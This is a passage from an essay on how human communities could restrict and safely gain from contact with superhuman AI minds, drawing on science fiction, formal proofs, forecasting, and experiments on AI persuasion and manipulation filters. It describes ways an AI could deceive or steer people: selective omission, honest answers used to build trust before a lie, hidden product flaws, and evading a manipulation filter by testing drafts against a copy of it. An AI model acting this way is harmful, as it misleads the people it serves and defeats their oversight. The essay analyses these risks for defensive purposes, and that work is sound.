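Rescuers can sensibly draw a line, though, between natural disasters and events that result partly from people's own choices, such as war or tyranny. An earthquake has nothing to do with what Sarjenka's people believe or have decided, so preventing it leaves them as free as before. Picard also worries that nobody can foresee the consequences of a rescue, but that is a weak reason to let everyone die, because they would then have no future at all.

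Picard gives way when he hears Sarjenka begging for help, and decides that a direct plea puts her case outside the directive. This exception favours people who can send a plea by radio. It also rewards breaking the rule, since Sarjenka could plead with Data only because he had answered her. Once the planet is safe, Picard has the doctor erase the girl's memory of the ship to limit the interference. That may well reduce the effect on the planet's history, but it intrudes on Sarjenka more than anything Data said to her, because it takes away her memory of a friendship without her permission.

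In "Homeward" (1994), the planet Boraal II is about to lose its atmosphere, and its people can't ask for help because they don't know that anyone else exists. Picard refuses to act. A human observer, Nikolai Rozhenko, secretly moves the people of one village into a room on the ship that can simulate any surroundings, and the crew then resettle them on another planet without telling them they have left home. One villager discovers the truth and kills himself. Everyone else on Boraal II dies.

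MetaFilter's *Star Trek* rewatch quotes a critic who accepts that the Prime Directive exists to avoid imperialism but finds it "appalling" to treat contaminating a culture as equivalent to letting it die. The best defence of Picard is that a fixed rule spares the crew from choosing which villages live, a power nobody should have. But refusing to help is also a choice, and it condemns every village without giving the people there a chance to decline help, since they have never heard of it.

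A rule for superhuman minds would therefore need an exception for deadly danger. If only a digital mind knows that a town's bridge is about to collapse, few people would want the law to stop it from warning them. But the exception would be easy to abuse, because often only the mind could tell how great the danger was.

### Trying to undo contact

In "Who Watches the Watchers" (1989), the hologram hiding a Federation observation post fails, and a villager named Liko sees the post. He is hurt, and the ship's doctor treats him on board and tries but fails to erase his memory. He goes home and tells his neighbours about a supreme being called the Picard. According to Memory Alpha's *Who Watches The Watchers (episode)*, two officers in disguise then try to persuade the village that he dreamt it, and fail. The chief anthropologist proposes that Picard issue some commandments, so that the new religion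 does as little harm as possible.

Picard refuses. He brings the village leader, Nuria, aboard and shows her that his people are mortal and that their doctors can't save everyone. Liko is not convinced until an arrow from his bow wounds Picard.

The crew had assumed that they could undo contact by hiding the traces. Each deception led to another, and the villagers regained their judgement only when someone told them the truth. A defender of concealment could fairly reply that the truth changed the villagers' history for good, since they wouldn't know about starships if the memory erasure had worked. Restoring people's judgement and restoring their earlier course of development are different aims, and after an accident one may have to be given up for the other.

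Reactor's *Who Watches the Watchers?* mocks the crew for refusing to use their transporter to rescue a captured colleague when the villagers have already seen so much. Still, a second exposure can do harm that the first didn't, because one strange story is easier to forget than two.

Picard's honesty also works better than similar honesty has in experiments. When researchers told people that a biased writing assistant had been steering them, their opinions did not move back.

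### Does natural development matter?

All these episodes take for granted that a society has a natural course and that outsiders should respect it. "Dear Doctor" (2002), which is set before the directive exists, tests that assumption. The Valakians are dying of a genetic disease and have sent out a ship to look for help. They share their planet with the Menk, a less advanced people whom the disease does not affect. The ship's doctor, Phlox, finds a cure but argues against handing it over. He says the Menk seem to be growing more intelligent and may flourish once the Valakians are gone. He asks Captain Archer to imagine that aliens had once given the Neanderthals an advantage over modern humans. Archer says that his crew "didn't come out here to play God" and agrees to withhold the cure, leaving medicine that will only ease the symptoms.

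John Stuart Mill explained what is wrong with this reasoning in his 1874 essay "Nature". If "natural" describes everything that happens, then giving the Valakians the cure would be natural too. If it describes only what happens without deliberate action, then all medicine is unnatural, including the treatment Valakian doctors give. Neither meaning gives a reason to withhold a cure. Phlox can't justify withholding it by appealing to evolution either, because natural selection has no plan for the Menk that anyone could obstruct.

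Phlox would have had a stronger argument if he had appealed to fairness. The Valakians treat the Menk as inferiors, and curing the Valakians might prolong that arrangement for centuries. That is still a poor reason to let a whole people die, though it does give Phlox reason to bargain for better treatment of the Menk before handing over the cure.

The idea worth keeping from the appeal to natural development is that people should make their own history. On this reading, a change deserves respect because the people concerned chose it or worked it out, even if the idea came from abroad. Japan's borrowing from the West in the nineteenth century would largely qualify, since its government chose what to take, though under threat. The Valakians' search for a cure would qualify too, so this version of the principle counts against Archer's decision. It also entitles the islanders to decide what happens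 to their music, even if the old tunes die out as a result.

### Stories from the other side

*Hard to Be a God* (1964), a novel by the Soviet writers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, shows how painful non-interference can be for the observer. Anton, a historian from a peaceful future Earth, lives under a false name in a medieval kingdom whose rulers are murdering everyone who can read. He may smuggle scholars out but not overthrow the government. He asks one of them, a doctor called Budakh, what he would request from a god, and then finds fault with each answer. If the god gave everyone food, the strong would take it from the weak. If he removed the cruel, the strongest of those left would take their place. If he gave people everything they wanted, they would lose the will to live and become something like his pets. Budakh finally asks the god either to remake humanity from the beginning or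 to let it go its own way. Anton says he feels too much pity to do that. After soldiers kill the woman he loves, he slaughters his way through the city without doing the kingdom any good.

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels defend intervention. The Culture is a rich society run by superhuman machines called Minds, and its agents secretly steer less advanced societies away from slavery and tyranny. In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Culture's attempt to end a caste system sets off a civil war that kills some five billion people. In *The State of the Art* (1989), a Culture ship visits Earth in 1977 and decides to leave it alone as a control group, to see how a society fares without help. A council comparing a shielded town with an exposed one would face the same moral difficulty, because intervention might have saved someone in the shielded town.

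Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953) shows contact from the perspective of the less advanced species. The alien Overlords end war and poverty and lend humans a device for viewing the past, which within days destroys most people's faith in their religions. Nobody argues with them or lies to them. Humans grow comfortable and produce little new art or science, so some start an island colony to keep creative life going. The Overlords don't stop them, but they also don't reveal that they are waiting for humanity's children to transform into something no longer human. A rule against dishonesty would have forbidden this secrecy, but it wouldn't have prevented the loss of faith.

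In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), published twenty years before *Star Trek* used the term, robots follow a Prime Directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take it literally. They forbid driving and most hobbies because people might get hurt, and operate on the brains of those who remain unhappy. The hero ends up with nothing to do and pretends to be content so that they won't operate on him. This rule has the opposite problem from Starfleet's, which lets a captain stand by while people die. A law for superhuman minds would have to let people both receive help and refuse it.

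### Endings that the author chooses

Stories like these can show that two attractive principles conflict. A single coherent case is enough, even if it is neither true nor likely. After hearing about Boraal II, anyone who believes both that outsiders should never alter a society's course and that they should save people when they easily can has to give up or limit one of those beliefs.

Fiction can't show how often a rule of non-interference works. The engineers in "Pen Pals" save the planet because the writers chose that ending, and a different ending could have made the same rescue a warning against meddling. In another episode, quoted by Ready Steady Cut, Picard claims that interference with less developed civilisations is "invariably disastrous". His evidence is fictional history, but the real record is more mixed, as the lasting gains in schooling around the Jesuit missions suggest. Banks's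 narrator reports that the Culture can prove statistically that its interventions do good, but those statistics are fictional too.

The choice of plots also distorts the picture. Uneventful compliance with the directive makes dull television, so viewers mostly see the rule being tested. In one episode, a retired admiral accuses Picard of breaking it nine times in about three and a half years. A real service with that record might conclude that the rule was badly drafted, but in a television series the violations are there to supply plots.

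### Neighbours who already know

In 1973 the astronomer John A. Ball proposed a similar idea as a scientific conjecture. According to his zoo hypothesis, humans have found no sign of extraterrestrial civilisations because those civilisations have set Earth aside, like a nature reserve, and avoid being noticed. The hypothesis is hard to test, because civilisations that hid well would look the same to us as civilisations that didn't exist. It also requires every civilisation to cooperate. If a hundred civilisations each had a 99% chance of staying quiet for some period, independently of one another, the chance that all of them did would be only about 37%.

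Ball's zoo and most of the Prime Directive depend on people not knowing about their neighbours. Humans who live with digital minds would know about them from the beginning, because humans would have built the first ones. Section 1 of the Directive would therefore never apply to these humans, and they would have only the weaker protection of Section 2.

The directive also assumes separate worlds. A captain who thinks his presence is doing harm can usually fly away, but a digital mind that teaches in the island's school and runs its clinic can't leave without causing much harm, and its presence alone may change people. "The Masterpiece Society" (1992) comes close to this. Picard's crew openly help an isolated human colony survive a disaster, and some of the colonists then ask to leave with the ship. Riker says that the directive did not apply because the colonists were human, but Picard still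 fears that the visit may have destroyed their way of life.

In *Star Trek*, protection weakens once a society has developed far enough, usually by building faster-than-light engines. That makes sense if the society can then look after itself. But biological humans would probably fall further behind digital minds every year, so a protection that ended at some level of human development would end while people's need for it was still growing.

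The Prime Directive doesn't bind ordinary Federation citizens either, so a trader can interfere in ways that a Starfleet captain can't. A similar rule for digital minds would cover those working for governments but not the widower's assistant, which works for a company.

The duty in Section 2 to keep within a society's own restrictions transfers best, because it lets the weaker side decide how much interference is too much. In "First Contact" (1991), the leader of a planet that is about to develop faster-than-light travel meets Picard, decides that his people aren't ready, and asks him to leave. Picard does, and the planet slows its space programme. The leader can keep the visit secret from his people while he decides, but humans living among digital minds could not hide their presence. A duty to respect restrictions also helps only where a society has adopted some. Under Section 2 as written,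 the digital composers could keep playing at noon until the islanders passed a law about music.

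## Which benefits of contact can people accept without trusting the source?

A community that restricts its dealings with superhuman minds still has to decide what to accept from them. Bostrom and Shulman expect that advanced AI could give humans perfect health, very long lives and enormous wealth. People can verify some benefits even if the source is lying. Suppose a digital mind tells the community that 8,633 is 89 times 97. Finding those factors takes some searching, but anyone who can multiply can confirm them in a minute.

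Few benefits are that easy to check. The islanders might want mathematical proofs, predictions, finished goods, medical or policy advice, arguments about values, and companionship, listed roughly from easiest to hardest to check. Even a benefit that passes every check can give the stronger mind influence over people, because that mind chose to offer it and people may come to depend on it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

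A formal proof is a mathematical argument written so that a computer can check every step. In Lean, a widely used language for such proofs, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 problems, mostly the work of an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen more.

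The kernel catches mistakes that a tired reader misses, such as a sign error. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes earlier models burying a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Human checking is also slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through thirty of the manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof.

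If the kernel has no bugs and the proof adds no axioms, a Lean proof guarantees that the formal statement follows from the standard axioms, but the statement may not mean what people think it means. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 500 − 900 = 0. Suppose the digital bridge-builder offers the river town a proof that its bridge's capacity minus its load never falls below zero. If the builder has used natural numbers, Lean will accept the proof even for a bridge that can bear 500 tonnes and is carrying 900.

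People therefore have to read the statement themselves, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and his co-authors wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that the written explanation beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The theorem is true, but the proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted that proof, even though the original argument was wrong.

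Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For one estimate, the written proof assumes control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that this proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So people who distrust the source can accept the theorem, but they would have to check the explanation separately.

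To accept a mathematical result without trusting its source, people need access to the proof. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind modern physics, has a rigorous foundation. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until others can examine the proof, accepting the result means trusting OpenAI and the committee.

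### What a correct theorem can still change

A great advantage of formal proofs from a superhuman mind is that nobody has to read them. A computer can check a proof and report only whether it passed, so the mind cannot manipulate a reader through its choice of words. If humans also write the questions, the mind can do little beyond choosing which ones to leave unanswered.

The freedom to withhold answers still matters, because a mind with enough foresight can steer people by what it leaves out. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model and published results on 372. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too. A similar list for a superhuman mind would show which questions it had not answered, but not whether it was unable or unwilling to answer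 them.

It is also unclear who wrote all of OpenAI's questions. Some were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed some of the problems itself. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked. A mind that chose both the questions and the answers could steer a field towards certain subjects without proving anything false.

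AI could change how mathematicians work even if every theorem were correct, and their work is already changing. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warned in September that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas.

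Dependence is a further danger. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among those solved and could not understand the paper. People can use a theorem whose proof they don't understand, but it teaches them little about how to prove the next one. This need not always happen, since OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that an earlier AI-generated result, a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, has already inspired further work.

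### Predictions and finished goods

People can check a forecaster by waiting to see what happens. One common score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and over many forecasts a forecaster does best by stating the probabilities it believes. Suppose a mind believes that the chance of a flood is 70%. If it says 70%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If it exaggerates and says 90%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², or 0.25.

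The score works less well when the forecast affects the outcome. If a trusted mind announces that the island's only bank will fail, people may rush to withdraw their savings and cause the failure. If it announces that the bank will survive, they may leave their savings there and the bank may survive. Either forecast could earn a perfect score, so the mind could choose the bank's fate and keep its record. The islanders could avoid this by asking only about things they can't affect, such as earthquakes. They could also seal forecasts until the event is over, but then nobody could act on a warning. Even a good record doesn't prove that a mind will stay honest, because it could answer small questions truthfully to build trust and then lie about a large one.

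Finished goods look easier to judge than forecasts because people can test whether a battery works, but tests can miss a deliberate flaw. If one battery in a thousand has a dangerous fault, testing 3,000 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty battery. A deliberate flaw, however, could be in every battery and cause trouble only in conditions that nobody tests. Bostrom and Shulman raise this problem for AIs that two rivals build together to enforce a treaty, because the less capable party may fail to detect a "Trojan horse" that the other has hidden. Such a flaw is harder to hide in a sack of wheat than in a computer. The islanders would be safer still if they received only the design and built the product themselves from parts they understood.

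Even a flawless product can change a society. A pill that let people live to 150 would alter marriage, inheritance and the age at which people take over the family farm, without its maker having to argue for any of those changes. The island could limit its dependence by keeping a few years' supply and some people who still know how to manage without the pill. These precautions would cost money every year and seem wasteful until they were needed.

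### Advice for one patient or one town

People can test a digital doctor's general claims the same way they test any other doctor's. Human researchers can give a recommended drug to a randomly chosen half of a large group of patients and compare the two halves' results. They can also compare how well the doctor's patients do with similar patients treated elsewhere.

Advice given to one person is much harder to check. If the doctor tells an 80-year-old woman to refuse an operation and she dies two years later, nobody will know whether the operation would have helped. The advice also includes value judgements, such as how much discomfort another year of life is worth. A town that follows a mind's advice on housing has the same difficulty, because it can't see what would have happened if it had ignored the advice.

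Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) proposes testing whether people answer questions about a subject better or worse after talking to an AI about related matters. If they do systematically worse, the AI may be misleading them. Evaluators could also look for contradictions in what the AI tells different audiences. These tests would catch an AI doctor that left patients with false ideas about surgery, but not one that gave them accurate ideas and steered their choice by emphasis. The risk of such steering is the main reason to send advice through an intermediary that can question it.

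### When the benefit is a change of belief

A conversation can benefit people by changing what they believe. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, compared with a control group who chatted about something else, and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found 127 true and one misleading.

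Later studies support the finding and help explain it. Esther Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. In another follow-up, the effect largely disappeared when the researchers told the model to persuade without using facts. This looks like the best kind of influence, in which people give up a false belief because they see good evidence against it.

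But the same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracies. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and a different group of colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against a theory that people were unsure about. Arguing for the theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief. People also rated the model that promoted conspiracies more favourably. Feeling well informed after such a conversation is therefore no evidence that what the model said was true. In the 2024 experiment, the assurance of accuracy came from outside the conversation, from researchers who chose which side the model argued and a fact-checker who examined its claims.

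When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies. Forethought would call this a gain in "asymmetric persuasion", meaning the ability to persuade people of true things compared with the ability to persuade them of anything. A superhuman mind might narrow that gap by selecting true facts that lead people to false conclusions.

Correcting people's beliefs may also do little for their judgement. In the four-week study mentioned earlier, a chatbot kept correcting people's mistakes, and they became less accurate without it. A community that wanted corrected beliefs without this dependence would have to test people on new claims with the chatbot switched off.

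### Arguments about values, and company

An argument about values usually contains some claims that people can check. If a digital mind urges the islanders to stop eating octopus because octopuses feel pain, biologists can examine the evidence about pain and a logician can look for gaps in the reasoning. But experiments can't determine how much an octopus's pain should matter. The mind could still be right, and people have sometimes needed outsiders to show them that a custom was cruel. That benefit would be a change in the islanders' values, so they can't receive it and also keep their values exactly as they were.

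Friendship is similar. The widower could check that a digital companion takes no commission and has never asked him for money. But he can't have its friendship without being changed by it, because friends give each other new interests and talk each other out of bad ideas. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change people so much that they can't judge beforehand what the experience will be worth to them. If a long friendship with a superhuman mind is like this, the widower will learn little from a trial month, and by the time he can judge the friendship, he will be judging it as someone it has helped to shape.

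Companions still differ, and an inspector could rule out one that earns more when its user sees less of his family.

### The wrong of keeping people ignorant

Shutting out superhuman minds altogether would lead to preventable deaths. If a disease kills 20 islanders a year and a nearby superhuman mind knows the cure, fifty years of isolation means a thousand deaths. Importing the medicine alone would prevent most of them, so this is a stronger argument against total isolation than against strict limits.

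The stronger objection is that isolation wrongs people by keeping them from knowing things, even if it keeps them healthy. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that silencing an opinion robs everyone else, including those who disagree with it. If the opinion is right, they lose the chance to correct an error, and if it is wrong, they lose the clearer understanding that comes from answering it. Mill's second point is weaker here, because the islanders may be unable to answer a superhuman mind even when it is wrong. His first point is stronger, because such a mind might know of many more of their errors than any human critic.

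When adults choose isolation, they also make that choice for their children. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin, whose Christian community limits its use of modern technology, to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed the case in a 1980 essay, arguing that children have a "right to an open future", which adults violate if they close off choices that a child should be able to make once grown. For example, a girl can't choose to learn physics from a digital mind if she has never heard that one could teach her.

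A defender of isolation can reply that every upbringing closes off something, and that a child raised on the digital composers' music may never be able to love the old tunes. Feinberg's argument supports telling the young what lies outside and letting them leave as adults, but it does not show that the island must open its schools to digital minds.

### Four regimes compared

Between isolation and unrestricted contact, a community could choose from at least four regimes.

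| Regime | What people keep | What they lose | Influence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods only | Medicines, materials, machines | Explanations, warnings, advice, company | Which goods arrive, and reliance on the supplier |
| Checkable claims only | Proofs, scored forecasts, designs they can build and test | Goods too complex to build, and most personal advice | Which subjects advance, and forecasts that affect events |
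| Advice through intermediaries | Most advice, after checking | Speed, and close ties with the stronger minds | Whatever the intermediary misses or adds |
| Open contact with disclosure | Nearly everything, including teaching and friendship | Protection from open and skilful persuasion | Nearly all of it |

Under the first regime, a woman with a rare cancer gets a pill, and nobody can tell her how it works. Under the second, human chemists receive the formula, test it and learn something they can use on other cancers, but she may die while they work. Under the third, she can also ask whether the treatment makes sense at her age, and an intermediary checks the answer before she hears it. Under the fourth, she can talk directly to the digital doctor when she is most frightened and perhaps most in need of it. She will also be very easy to persuade then, even though the doctor will have told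 her who made it and what its goals are.

The first regime is less cautious than it seems, because it gives people the benefits without the knowledge they would need to judge them or to manage on their own. The second does more for their independence and should probably be the starting point, with an exception for urgent medicines that human chemists can test but not yet make. It would still be hard to live under for long, because the islanders could learn any theorem the mind could prove but would not be allowed to ask it whether they were treating their children well.

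## Can an intermediary on the human side make contact safe?

People may want a superhuman mind's advice on questions whose answers they can't check, such as whether they are treating their children well. They could get it through an intermediary loyal to them, like one of Bostrom and Shulman's guardian AIs, which would, among other things, help people evaluate other AIs' arguments.

### One message, step by step

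Suppose the superhuman mind that wants the farmer's land writes to her: "Your father would not have wanted you to face another winter like the last. Wheat has fallen 12% this year, three of your neighbours have sold, and the offer ends on Friday."

Her intermediary opens the letter first. It separates the claims about wheat, neighbours and Friday from the remark about her father, which nobody can check and is probably there to move her. It then checks the claims and finds that the wheat figure is right, but only two neighbours have sold, and the third has leased out his fields. The Friday deadline is real, but the buyer set it and could extend it.

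Next, the intermediary restates the corrected claims in plain words, without the letter's order or tone. It adds what the letter left out, for instance that wheat had risen 20% over the previous two years and that eight other neighbours have kept their land. Finally, it either passes the result on, with or without a warning, or blocks it.

The farmer also loses something in this process, because she may want to think about her father before she sells. The same treatment would make a friend's letter read like a memo. The intermediary also has to choose which omissions to repair. A duty of balanced disclosure raises the same problem, but here a system with no stake in the sale makes the choice.

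Lighter designs leave the original text unchanged. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes "rhetoric highlighting", in which software breaks a text into explicit and implied claims, looks up the works it cites, and searches for faults such as loaded language and selective quotation. It then underlines the faults most worth a reader's attention and explains each in a line. Forethought estimates that annotating an hour's reading, about 600 sentences, could take 3 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That would cost at least a dollar, and perhaps tens or hundreds. Few people would pay this for everything they read, but it would be a small expense for someone deciding whether to sell a farm.

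The same sketches include a proposal to add context notes across the whole internet, like those the social network X attaches to posts when readers from across the political spectrum find the notes helpful. AI systems would write the notes and predict which ones readers would approve of. Because the system relies on readers' approval, it would work badly on any subject where a superhuman mind had already convinced most readers.

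A "guardian" proposal on LessWrong would put software between a person and a video site or news feed, rearranging what the site offers to serve the person's long-term satisfaction instead of maximizing their time on the site. This comes closest to helping the islanders because it covers their surroundings as well as their letters, though it could not stop music that drifts across the water.

### Labels, warnings and alerts in experiments

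Researchers have tested simple forms of protection on people talking to today's chatbots. The weakest is to tell people who wrote a message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by almost ten percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect.

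*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar failure with chatbots that flatter their users and agree with them too readily. Detailed warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not make them less susceptible to its advice. This may be because flattery works by making people feel understood, and a warning does not remove that feeling.

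Warnings have worked better against chatbots that argue for a position. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* describes two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a model that usually argued against their political views. Some first read a short paragraph explaining that people can prompt such models to persuade and that the models may present only one side. Their opinions changed about 48% less than those of people who got no warning. Also telling people which way the model would argue had no detectable further benefit. The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally, but the experiments do not show whether it would also make them resist an accurate and helpful argument.

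Alerts during a conversation are closer to what an intermediary would do. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat and barks when a separate AI model detects one of five manipulative patterns, such as flattery or favouring a brand. In the study, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that followed a script of ten manipulations. People without the dog took the option the chatbot was pushing 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for people who saw alerts they could dismiss. At one point the chatbot praised the more expensive and lower-rated of two hotels. Half of the people without the dog chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw the alerts.

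Making people type a reply to each alert gave no clear extra benefit, though with only 30 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed one. The alerts also did not make people better at spotting manipulation themselves. Four-fifths of participants never reported a manipulative message, although they could do so with one click. If people resist manipulation only when an alert warns them, they may be no safer once the alerts are gone.

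The largest effect comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, in which 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as getting them to take financial risks. Participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards that aim on a 100-point scale without protection, and 3.3 points when on-screen notices named the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives.

However, these notices drew on the chatbot's own plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply, so nothing had to detect the tactics. The researchers had first tried to identify them from the text alone, but two researchers who labelled 100 replies agreed only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with either. The experiment therefore shows how much accurate notices could help, but a superhuman mind is unlikely to supply the plan that made these notices accurate.

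Mistaken alerts can do harm as well. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe earlier research on systems that check information as people receive it. The systems helped people tell true from false without measurable extra mental effort, but could steer them away from accurate content when wrong.

### The arithmetic of errors

Suppose an intermediary reads 10,000 messages, of which 1% are manipulative, and that it judges 95% of each kind correctly.

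| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All messages | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags are correct, or 16%. Honest messages are so much more common that a small error rate on them produces most of the flags. For half the flags to be correct, the intermediary could flag no more than about 1% of honest messages while still catching 95% of the manipulative ones.

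The filter is still useful. Among the messages it lets through, about one in 1,900 is manipulative, compared with one in 100 before. The harm from false alarms depends on what the intermediary does with flagged messages. If it blocks them, the farmer loses 495 honest messages, perhaps including one about a disease in her wheat. If it only adds a warning, she loses a few seconds each time, but she may start to ignore all the warnings after finding that five out of six are wrong.

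The barking dog's measured error rates show the same problem. In the group with dismissable alerts, it missed on average 1.3 of the ten scripted manipulations and barked at about four of the other 18 messages. About two-thirds of its alerts were therefore correct, but only because more than a third of the messages were manipulative. At the same error rates, only about one alert in 27 would be correct if 1% of messages were manipulative.

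Treating senders differently would help. If 30% of one sender's messages were manipulative, an intermediary with the original 95% accuracy would be right about 89% of the messages it flagged from that sender. Forethought suggests tracking how often each source's past claims, predictions and promises have held up, and an intermediary could use that record to decide when to be strict. As with forecasts, though, a good record doesn't prove that a sender will stay honest.

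### When the sender can try again

A manipulative message has a 5% chance of getting past this filter. If attempts were independent, a sender would have a better than even chance of getting at least one message through in 14 attempts and a 95% chance in 60. Cutting off a sender after three flagged messages would reduce that chance to about 14%, provided the sender couldn't return under another name. The rule would also silence some honest people who write bluntly.

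The sender could learn from each failure, so real attempts would not be independent. With a copy of the intermediary, it could test a million drafts in private and send only one that passed. The intermediary's 95% accuracy on ordinary messages would be weak evidence of how well it handles messages chosen because they pass. Bostrom and Shulman describe a similar danger for digital minds, where experiments on exact copies could reveal psychological weaknesses and let an attacker perfect a method that works on every copy. An intermediary shared by a million households would be an attractive target.

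Households could reduce this risk by using different intermediaries and changing them often. They could also keep secret how the intermediaries work, but then independent experts could not inspect them for fairness.

### Christiano and Wei Dai on ordinary conversation

Some manipulation might look exactly like ordinary conversation. Wei Dai raised this problem in an online exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described a future in which automated systems read his messages first and told him what each was meant to achieve. Dai imagined ordering his own AI to talk to Christiano in Dai's name, for years if necessary, until Christiano adopted some moral theory and began to spread it. The AI would avoid anything a filter might flag. Dai asked how Christiano's filter could tell this from a normal conversation about ethics.

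Dai could think of one method, in which the filter keeps a model of what the real Dai would say and treats anything unusual as a sign that an AI has manipulated him. But if Dai reached a surprising conclusion by himself, his own AI might warn him that Christiano's filter would flag it as manipulation. Moral progress would then depend on what filters predicted people would think. A bad filter would also be hard to correct, because a proposal to improve it might be another attack.

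Christiano proposed a different filter, which would judge a message by its likely effect on the reader rather than by whether the sender was malicious. He argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If an attacker writes a thousand messages and picks the one most likely to mislead, an equally capable defender can foresee the same effect and explain the error to the reader.

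He also argued that if his AI knew everything the attacker knew, the attacker could not push the AI's conclusions in a predictable direction. Suppose the farmer's guardian thinks selling is equally likely to be good or bad for her. After an ordinary conversation, she agrees to a good sale 80% of the time and to a bad one 40% of the time, so her agreement raises the probability that the sale is good to 67%. But if a superhuman persuader can win her agreement 95% of the time in either case, her agreement is no evidence, and the guardian should stay at 50%. The persuader may still have fooled the farmer, and to protect her the guardian would have to change her mind back or refuse to carry out her instructions.

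Dai replied that the attacker's false claim might be philosophical, in which case Christiano and his AI might be unable to find the error unless they already knew which kinds of reasoning lead to true conclusions in philosophy. Christiano acknowledged the related difficulty that a defender sees the message the attacker sent but not the natural alternatives it rejected, so the defender may be unable to tell whether a run of arguments for one conclusion is a trick or a sign that the conclusion is right. He thought this could happen only when the answer depended on something that other people knew but he and his AI did not.

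Christiano suggested that people could postpone hard moral questions until after the most dangerous period of AI development. Meanwhile, they could tell their AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. He was more worried that people would not wait, and would keep arguing online and tell their AIs not to protect them.

Christiano's argument is persuasive when the two sides are equally capable and a defender can identify the reader's mistake, such as a false belief about wheat prices. Dai's is stronger when the subject is values or the sender is much more capable. Lukas Finnveden mentions a partial remedy in Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), based on a suggestion by Tom Davidson. Developers could train an AI to recognise arguments that persuade people equally well whether the conclusion is true or false. Urging someone to act before Friday, for example, may sell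 a bad battery as easily as a good one. Finnveden hopes that training on questions with known answers will also help the AI in ethics. It might well catch familiar tricks there, but nobody could check its judgement of a new moral argument against a known answer.

### Too weak to judge, or strong enough to manipulate

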